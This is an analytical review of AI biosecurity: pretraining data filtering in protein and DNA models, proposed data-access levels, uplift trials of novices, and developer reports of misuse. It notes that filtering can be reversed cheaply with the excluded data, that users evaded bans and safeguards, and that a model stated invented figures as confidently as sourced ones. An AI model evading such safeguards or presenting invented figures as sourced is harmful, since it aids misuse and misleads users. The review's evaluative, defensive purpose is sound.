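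Labels alone are not enough to filter out viral data. Some collections come from bulk sequencing of soil or seawater, where nobody knows which organism each fragment came from. Some non-viral proteins also closely resemble viral ones. A developer can address both problems by removing any sequence that is similar enough to one labelled as viral. But a label gives only an entry's origin, and many viruses infect only bacteria, so someone still has to decide which labels to exclude.

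### ESM3-open and Evo 2

ESM3-open is a small version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, that EvolutionaryScale released for anyone to download. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe how they filtered its training data in the supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*. They listed about 4 million viral sequences, along with sequences from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They then removed the 10.6 million training sequences that closely matched any of these, less than 1% of the more than two billion in the collections. They also deleted 14% of the keywords that describe what a protein does, so that users could not prompt the model with terms related to viruses or toxins.

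To measure how the filter affected performance, the team trained a second model with the same amount of computing but no filter. On viral proteins, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects was 0.28 for the unfiltered model and 0.17 for ESM3-open. On other proteins, it was 0.46 and 0.45. A standard table of amino-acid substitutions, which contains no information about the protein family, also scores about 0.17 on viral proteins. The team concluded that ESM3-open had essentially no information about how the viral families in the test had evolved.

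Predictions of the shapes of viral proteins worsened much less, with scores falling from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rules that determine how a protein folds are presumably similar in viruses and other organisms, so a model can learn much about them without viral examples.

Even the unfiltered model performed poorly on viruses, which limits how much capability filtering could remove. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* describes the same weakness in ESM-2, an earlier model whose training data included viruses.

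Evo 2 is much larger, with up to 40 billion weights, and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) report that they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Because they were releasing the weights, code and training data, they wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease.

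The resulting model was poor at predicting the kind of genome excluded from its training data. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when Brixi and colleagues tried to make it produce such proteins, the output was effectively random. They took this as a sign that the exclusion had worked, but warned that further training for a specific task might get around it.

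### A controlled test of the filter

Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done with the missing genomes, as Aaron Maiwald and colleagues point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). For a controlled experiment, the team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, trained protein models from scratch on the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, all with the same amount of training.

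The team defined four nested sets of proteins to exclude from the training data. The narrowest contained proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the training entries. The second contained proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the third contained proteins from every virus. The broadest added proteins from other organisms that are closely related to viral ones, bringing the total to 4.8%. At the largest model size, the team trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest exclusions.

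Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting hidden letters in viral proteins. For the model with 650 million weights, the broadest exclusion raised the average penalty by 0.161. Because the penalty is logarithmic, the model typically gave the correct letter about 15% less probability than the unfiltered model did. The narrowest exclusion lowered the probability by about 10%. The broadest exclusion removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised the penalty only 1.6 times as much. On non-viral proteins, the penalty changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, which is less than 1% in probability.

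Filtering out viral data reduced performance on viral proteins more in bigger models. On mutation ranking, the drop was statistically clear only at the two largest sizes, where the correlation fell by 0.068 and 0.124. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it, so filtering blocked roughly two-thirds of the improvement, although the uncertainty is wide, from 40% to 87%. On non-viral proteins, filtered models improved with size almost as much as unfiltered ones. As in Rathi and Radford's experiments on medical text, larger filtered models still did better on the excluded subject than smaller ones.

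Much of the average decline came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses. In the largest model, they accounted for about 77% of the lost ability to predict hidden letters, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. On mutation ranking, six of the 31 viral tests involved retroviruses, and those six accounted for slightly more than half of the total fall. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the team could be confident that the ranking had become worse.

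Filtering probably reduced performance most on retroviruses because the unfiltered models were best at them. The experiment is good evidence that a filter can remove an ability a model would otherwise have, but much weaker evidence that filtering protects equally against all viruses. A developer who reported only the average could give a misleading impression of safety.

The cost of training also limited the study. The team trained each model only once, so some differences between model sizes could be chance. They used a single design, which handles viral proteins less well than some others, and stopped after less than a third of the training that the original ESM-2 received. The gap was still widening when they stopped, which suggests that full training would have made the filter look more effective. The tests also measure skill with viral proteins in general, and no benchmark yet converts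 such a score into a level of danger.

Someone who holds the excluded data could restore the lost performance of even the largest model for about $80 of computing.

### Why the holder of the data matters

At $80, computing is not a serious obstacle. Neither is access to the weights when a developer has published them, which is common in this field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, 82.5% of which had at least one open-source component. The remaining obstacle is the data, and the $80 does not include the cost of finding and preparing it.

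For text models, the cost of obtaining the filtered data could be high. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing EleutherAI's text filter would take less than $100 of computing, but only for someone who already had a suitable collection of documents. For protein models, the cost of obtaining the data is usually low because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases. Evo 2 and ESM3-open were trained without viral data, but other people can still obtain it.

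Removing only some viral families from the training data generally made the model worse at those families and not at others, which favours controls on data. The model had relied on examples from each family instead of generalising from related families. If larger models behave the same way, withholding data on a family would limit what they could do with it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that governments or developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

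### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the data before AI developers can get it. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, according to how much each type is likely to help a model gain dangerous abilities. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name. The vast majority of biological data would be in BDL-0, with no restrictions.

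Each level of control keeps most of the safeguards from the levels below it and adds others, so the smallest and riskiest datasets are the most heavily restricted.

| Level | Condition for access | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Accredited identity | Hardware security keys, watermarks for tracing leaks |
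| BDL-3 | Approval of the intended use | Secure research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, fuller records of the data's history |

The top two levels require secure environments, where researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. Training a large AI model inside such a system would be harder because it needs far more computing power. The operator would also have to stop researchers from taking out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Some of the other safeguards are also immature. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark in a genetic sequence may not survive editing.

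The proposal covers only newly created data. Yassif argues that withdrawing information that is already public would probably fail and could harm the public-health systems that depend on it. Most of the data needed to train future biological models does not exist yet, and producing it takes money and expertise, so there are fewer places to apply controls. The proposal could limit what later models learn from new experiments, but it would do little about the $80 result, which relied on public sequences.

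Bloomfield and colleagues also base the levels on the hardly tested assumption that data mainly teaches a model abilities closely related to what the data describes. If a model could learn the same things from large amounts of ordinary, unrestricted data, controlling the rarer kind would achieve little, and they say they would then have to revise the levels. The results on separate viral families support the assumption, but only for one fairly weak design.

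### Support for data controls and their cost

More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on biological data, but not these five levels specifically. They supported a statement from a February 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related article in *Science*, presents its proposed restrictions as an expansion of that statement, which four of the article's authors had supported. A news article, *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026), wrongly attributes the five-level proposal to an open letter from the whole group.

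According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the conference accepted any statement that at least 10% of attendees endorsed. The number of supporters therefore shows substantial interest in data controls but does not establish a consensus among biologists.

Restricting data would give up some of the benefits of open publication. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the example of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a research funder whose committees control access to human genetic data. Decisions there can take months, scientists have complained that some refusals seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Secure computing is also expensive, and the expense would be hardest on small laboratories.

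To limit these drawbacks, the authors want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write precise rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The government would pay for a shared computing platform and lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak. Participants in the H5N1 dispute wanted this kind of system for sharing sensitive results with approved researchers but could not find one. The authors also argue that tightly controlling a small amount of data could make it safer to release models openly, so some scientists might gain more access than they lost.

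The rules would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants, so the United States would need a new law. Under the proposal, the NIH could issue a first version for its own grantees if Congress was slow to act. Other countries with major biology laboratories would have to adopt similar rules, because data that one of them published freely would be available everywhere.

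No funder or government is known to have adopted the levels. Yassif mentions efforts to manage access at CEPI, which funds vaccine development, but does not connect them with the five levels. For now, developers decide for themselves which viruses to leave out. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Iraola Iribarren's article, Pannu, who helped write the proposal, said that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks and have to make their best guess.

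## Trials of whether model knowledge helps people

A developer deciding which data to leave out would want to know whether a model trained on those data helps anyone do harm. The model's test scores cannot show this, because the person using it also has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and do the work. Researchers therefore test it directly in uplift trials.

### Comparing a model with internet search

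In an uplift trial, people attempt a task that resembles part of making a weapon, such as writing a plan, answering a set of questions or making a harmless laboratory product. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group that can use a language model and the internet or to a control group that can use only the internet. If participants could choose their group, those who were most motivated or best with computers might choose the model, making it seem more helpful than it was.

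The simplest measure of uplift is the risk ratio. ("Risk" here means the chance of any outcome, including success.)

risk ratio = success rate with a model / success rate with the internet alone

If 20 of 100 people bake a good soufflé with a model's help and 10 of 100 manage it with search alone, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means no uplift.

Chance alone can produce a gap between two groups, especially if the groups are small. Researchers calculate a P value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the model made no difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if P is below 0.05. They also give an interval of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval is wide, they cannot tell from the trial whether the model was useless or fairly helpful.

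The difficulty of the task also affects whether a trial can show that a model helps. If almost everyone in the control group succeeds, the model has little room to improve on that, and if almost everyone in both groups fails, there are too few successes to compare. Laboratory trials have had both problems.

### Trials of written plans

In early trials, people produced written plans. RAND, an American policy research organisation, had people play attackers and draft plans with or without a language model. Its January 2024 report found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, according to the review by Chan and colleagues. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which was also not statistically significant.

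Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's. By 2025 Anthropic was getting different results. Participants in its trials had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed scoring guide. People using Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic attributes the change since RAND's experiment to better models. Better models probably explain most of it, but the experiments also had different participants and graders.

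The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet.

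More recent models appear to help people more with planning, but the plans still have serious faults. In June 2026 Anthropic described several exercises in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report that accompanies the model. Five teams of three people worked on catastrophic biological scenarios and reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. Stress-testing found critical gaps in every team's plans. The teams rated the uplift themselves, and people may overrate the help they get from a fluent tool.

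The same system card reports that, in a chemical exercise, non-experts with the model did significantly better than non-experts with only the internet. But reviewers found that invented figures in the model's output were worded as confidently as sourced ones. They could tell the two apart only by working out the numbers themselves, which a non-expert would struggle to do.

Another of Anthropic's exercises tested whether the model could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outscored all three teams with a specialist. Graders estimated that the work, which took the teams 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No team worked without the model to test that estimate, and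 six teams are too few to show that specialist knowledge no longer matters.

Before releasing its Beam model, Reflection AI gave novices five hours to plan a hazardous laboratory task using either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from another developer. The Beam group produced fewer plans that scored above zero, and its best score was lower. This kind of comparison can help assess whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from a model people could already use.

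Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. But the trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over search. It was also small, and one unusual result affected the comparison. The low scores are better evidence that these novices could not plan the work well in five hours than that the models did not help them.

All planning trials are weakened by the fact that language models are good at writing plans. A participant can paste the model's text into the answer, and the graders then partly score the model's writing. The trials also don't test whether participants can carry out the plan.

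### Small laboratory pilots

Anthropic ran its first laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and found no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so the model had little opportunity to help. Anthropic took the result as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that took about three days. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

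The threefold difference is weak evidence that the model helped. If the model had made no difference, random assignment would still have produced a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are a poor guide to how novices would do alone.

While preparing the study, the team watched volunteers work with a version of ChatGPT that could process video and speech. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

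Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that few people can complete without a model, split into stages that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. They doubt that such studies will usually be large enough for significance tests, and prefer detailed records of where people succeed and fail.

### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a subject related to biology. The funders included Sentinel Bio, which works on pandemic prevention, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

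*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which all participants had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The developers' safety classifiers were switched off.

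Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

There were five tasks, all using low-risk materials. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed the core sequence, which stood in for the work of making a virus from scratch. Before the trial, the team registered completion of all three as its main measure. The table combines that result with the success rates for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

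| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with models and five without completed the core sequence. The risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. P was 0.759, meaning that if the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead of the group without models.

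The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The control group's actual rate was 6.6%. The researchers later calculated that, at that rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but does little to rule out a moderate one.

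The model group did better on most of the other measures. In the cell-growing task, it succeeded about six days earlier, although the difference in success rates fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 80% against 63%. The team also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed each one except the final step of assembling DNA.

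The team pooled the results from all five tasks, allowing for differences in difficulty and in participants' ability. They estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 85.5% probability that the models help at all.

This estimate is probably the best single summary of how much the models of mid-2025 helped. But the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than one registered in advance. It also describes a typical task, while someone trying to make a virus would have to complete the whole sequence of tasks.

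The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast for the core sequence was 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% without models and 40% with them, possibly because they had forgotten how hard the work was when they were learning it.

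Participants had trouble using the models effectively. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped them work out what had gone wrong with an experiment. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models lost confidence that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

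The trial left out several things a real attacker would have to do. Staff supplied the materials and a working laboratory, and participants practised the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Luca Righetti, one of the paper's senior authors, writes in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory. They could underestimate it if, for example, a determined person spent months learning to use the models well, or other people built tools that made the models easier to use.

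### Why so few people assembled the DNA

Most participants failed at DNA assembly, the only task in which the model group did slightly worse. Participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them (21%) assembled the DNA, so the failures at first looked like a lack of practical skill.

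In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND offered a different explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reviewed the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 participants had asked for several materials, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones.

Altogether, 60 people in the model group had requested materials. In their last attempt, 27 used the wrong materials, and four more used the right materials with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded:

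12 / 56 ≈ 21%

12 / 29 ≈ 41%

Of the 48 people who requested materials but failed, 31 had made a mistake that practical skill could not have corrected. The other 17 failed despite having the right materials and method.

Rodriguez and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the models, which often gave wrong advice about what to use. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they expect that a trial with newer models could show more uplift.

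By a rough calculation, the model group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12 if all 60 people had used the right materials and 41% of them had succeeded. Its success rate on the task would have been 32%, compared with 18% for the internet group.

That figure is probably too high. People who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might have succeeded less often even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done, and say only that the success rate "could be as high as" 41%.

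The reanalysis also covers only one task and only the model group. The internet group did about equally well on this task, and its members may have made similar mistakes without any advice from a model. The reanalysis is strong evidence that practical skill was not the only obstacle, but it does not measure how much the difference between the groups would have changed if the model had given better advice.

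### Uplift on computer-based tasks

The same generation of models helped novices much more with work that needed only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing for AI developers. The study used 57 novices and eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. After statistical adjustment, the novices' accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with models.

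The paper describes people with models as 4.16 times more accurate, and Chan and colleagues repeat that wording. The figure is actually an odds ratio. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For accuracy *p*₁ with models and *p*₀ without:

odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

The rounded accuracies give an odds ratio of about 3.9, close to the published 4.16. Most readers would take "times more accurate" to mean the ratio of the accuracies themselves, which is 17/5, or about 3.4. The two measures are fairly close when success is rare but can differ widely when it is common. A rise from 50% to 80% has an odds ratio of 4, although the new accuracy is only 1.6 times the old one. The paper's interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, also applies to the odds ratio.

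Novices with access to language models scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and an average of about 22% for experts. On a test of routine molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%.

In the long virology task, however, the models made no clear difference. People without models scored 58%, and people with them scored 53%. Both groups had received the main scientific paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had already provided most of the help a model would have given. If so, much of a model's value to a novice may lie in finding and explaining the right source. But this task is weak evidence on its own, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

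The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices with models. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and some may have rejected correct ones. A benchmark score is therefore a poor predictor of uplift, because the person using the model may not get, or accept, its best answer.

The study has other limits. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between using models and not using them. Most of the tasks were benchmark questions, which models are known to be good at. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the participants could have used the answers in a laboratory.

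They also report that about 90% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. The evidence does not establish this, because someone who never mentions a refusal may not have met one, or may have received a vaguer answer without noticing.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The gap between the computer-based and laboratory results has revived an argument about whether a model trained on text can give a novice tacit knowledge, the skills that biologists learn through practice. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on AI bioweapons takes roughly the view that it cannot. Romero-Severson and colleagues also regard laboratory skill as one of the main barriers, and stress that describing a dangerous design is far from carrying it out.

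Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and earlier efforts to write down how to produce viruses. They think the parts of such work that matter for success can be put into words, so a language model can convey them.

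They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

Their examples don't establish that conclusion, though they do show that written guidance can help a lot. The bomber is one person who succeeded, and his case doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Chemicals also behave more predictably than living things. An expert can judge the advice in the conversations to be accurate without knowing whether a novice could follow it. The novices in the Active Site trial had newer models and eight weeks of practice, but few completed even the harmless core tasks.

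Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, make a more careful case that the barrier is weaker than it seems. They point out that tacit knowledge includes muscle memory, the knowledge of a group whose members have learned to work together, and expert judgement that could be written down but usually isn't, or is hard to find when it is. A language model is most likely to help with knowledge that someone has written down, since it could be in the training corpus.

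Jia and colleagues prefer to rank skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They believe the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, so a lack of expert judgement would be a poor safeguard.

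They support this with the large numbers of students and amateurs who learn laboratory work, including thousands who enter an international competition each year. However, their own estimates suggest that people learn more slowly without supervision, and most students have teachers, so these numbers are limited evidence about someone working alone and in secret.

Both sides can cite the Active Site results. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which many had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this challenges the usual assumption about tacit knowledge. Transformer reports that UK AISI's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But more than 90% of Active Site's participants failed to complete the core sequence, and 17 people in the model group failed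 to assemble the DNA even with the right materials and method.

The remaining disagreement is mainly about which skills a weapon would require, which no ethical trial can test directly. If basic skills are enough, a patient novice with good advice might acquire them, and the improvement in models since 2025 is worrying. If the work also requires diagnosing unfamiliar failures, eight weeks of harmless tasks provide little evidence of how much a model could help, because few participants reached that stage.

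### The lack of a newer laboratory trial

No published laboratory trial appears to have used models released in 2026. The Mythos 5 and Beam exercises were done on paper, and the best laboratory evidence comes from trials of models now more than a year old.

Time is a bigger obstacle to running these trials than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $2.9 million for the written test LAB-Bench. But the trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

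Righetti therefore proposes a separate series of trials, about every six months, to check whether the quicker written tests are still reliable. This would suit closed-weight models, because a developer could strengthen the safeguards if a trial found a problem after release, but not open-weight models, which developers cannot recall.

Active Site tested only whether models help novices carry out known procedures. Someone with training might ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes. Trials with experts would be even harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

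These trials also provide little evidence about how much of the help comes from particular text in the training corpus. None of them compared a group using a filtered model with a group using an unfiltered one, which would directly test whether removing weapons-related text makes a model less useful to an attacker. The filtered models that researchers have published so far are probably too weak for this comparison to be informative.

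After learning the Active Site results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with models would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published evidence that newer models avoid some of the mistakes. Parry and colleagues also asked how a much larger effect would change the risk of a major outbreak caused by people in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a new trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without.

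## Reports of misuse from deployed models

Developers can examine how people use the models they host, which gives them some evidence of who tries to misuse a model in practice. Uplift trials cannot provide this evidence because they use volunteers and harmless tasks. The most detailed public account for biology is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which includes five biological cases.

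### What a developer can see

When a classifier flags a request to a closed-weight model, investigators can read other conversations from the same account, check when the account was created and where its traffic seems to come from, and look for links to accounts the developer has already banned. They often learn more from this wider pattern than from a single request. In one of the five cases, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and the company investigated further partly because the work was planned for a military research institute.

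But the developer sees only what users type or upload, and has to guess at their reasons and at what happens in the laboratory. Sometimes users reveal the outcome. The same report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket, test-fired it, and came back within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. The biological cases include nothing as clear, though the labels on one researcher's data suggested that the research group had physical samples of the virus it was studying.

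Monitoring also depends on records of use, and Anthropic argues that developers must keep some of them to identify misuse. Developers of open-weight models have no such records when people run the models themselves.

### The five biological cases

The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people in the biological cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger.

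| Work | Help from Claude | Effect of the biological classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Virus research planned for a military institute | Editing of later research documents | Blocked the original grant request |
| Virus research discussed over several weeks | Planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Virus research at a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block the work |
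| A catalogue of toxins and software for designing new ones, with medical aims | Development of both | Largely did not block the work |
| Redesign of toxins on a computer for a national research programme | Research and progress reports | Largely did not block the work |

Anthropic banned the accounts, but not necessarily because it had found a weapons project. In both toxin cases, it said the reason was that the researchers had used Claude from a country where it does not offer the service. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that Anthropic did not know whether the military institute's research was meant for a weapon (Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Bans also have limited effect, as the operator of the service that the institute's researchers used was back within days.

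Some news coverage went further than the evidence. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic claimed only that the work could have supported such development, and much ordinary virology could too.

The five cases can't show how common such work is, because Anthropic chose the most notable activity it had found. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and counted roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and the company did not say how many of the rest it found concerning. CNN's report (McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*) wrongly describes all 35 as potentially concerning. To estimate a rate, outsiders would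 also need to know how many biology projects people run on Claude in total.

### What concealment can prove

In every case, Anthropic suspected that the researchers had government or military ties in a country it does not serve, or that they had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both, according to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams. Concealment looks suspicious, but how much it proves depends on how often innocent people do the same thing:

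odds of weapons work after seeing concealment = odds before × *P*(concealment | weapons work) / *P*(concealment | ordinary work)

A scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including vaccine research. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 99% of weapons researchers who use Claude from such a country hide their location, and 95% of other researchers do. Learning that a researcher there hid their location would then raise the odds that they work on weapons by only about 4%.

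Hiding the subject of the research is better evidence, because nobody needs to do that to get past a regional block. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain agents vague in progress reports. But a scientist might do this for an innocent reason, such as protecting unpublished results.

Outside experts disagreed about what the cases meant. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, told the New York Times that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who also read it early, said it provided real-world support for the fear that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building pathogens.

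Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was much more cautious. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The pathogens are current public-health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and the US military funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge a case, Koblentz would want to know the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations, the source of funding, and any other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme. Another expert, speaking anonymously, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe.

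Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Weber may be right about some of these researchers, but the report does not establish that any of them was developing a weapon.

Anthropic replies in advance to part of this objection with a historical example. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so a researcher could be contributing to a weapon without knowing it. The warning is fair, but it makes the suspicion very hard to disprove, since even a researcher's sincere denial would not count against it.

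### Trained researchers instead of novices

Most trials and many safeguards focus on novices. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a similar concern among more than 100 national security experts surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology. Of these, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two or three years. Respondents saw the main threat as AI making such work easier for less skilled people and states.

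The scientists in Anthropic's cases already had training, and at least some had access to laboratories. Basic instructions from a model would have added little. They wanted help with reading, planning, analysis, programming and writing, so the relevant measure of uplift is how much faster or better they worked.

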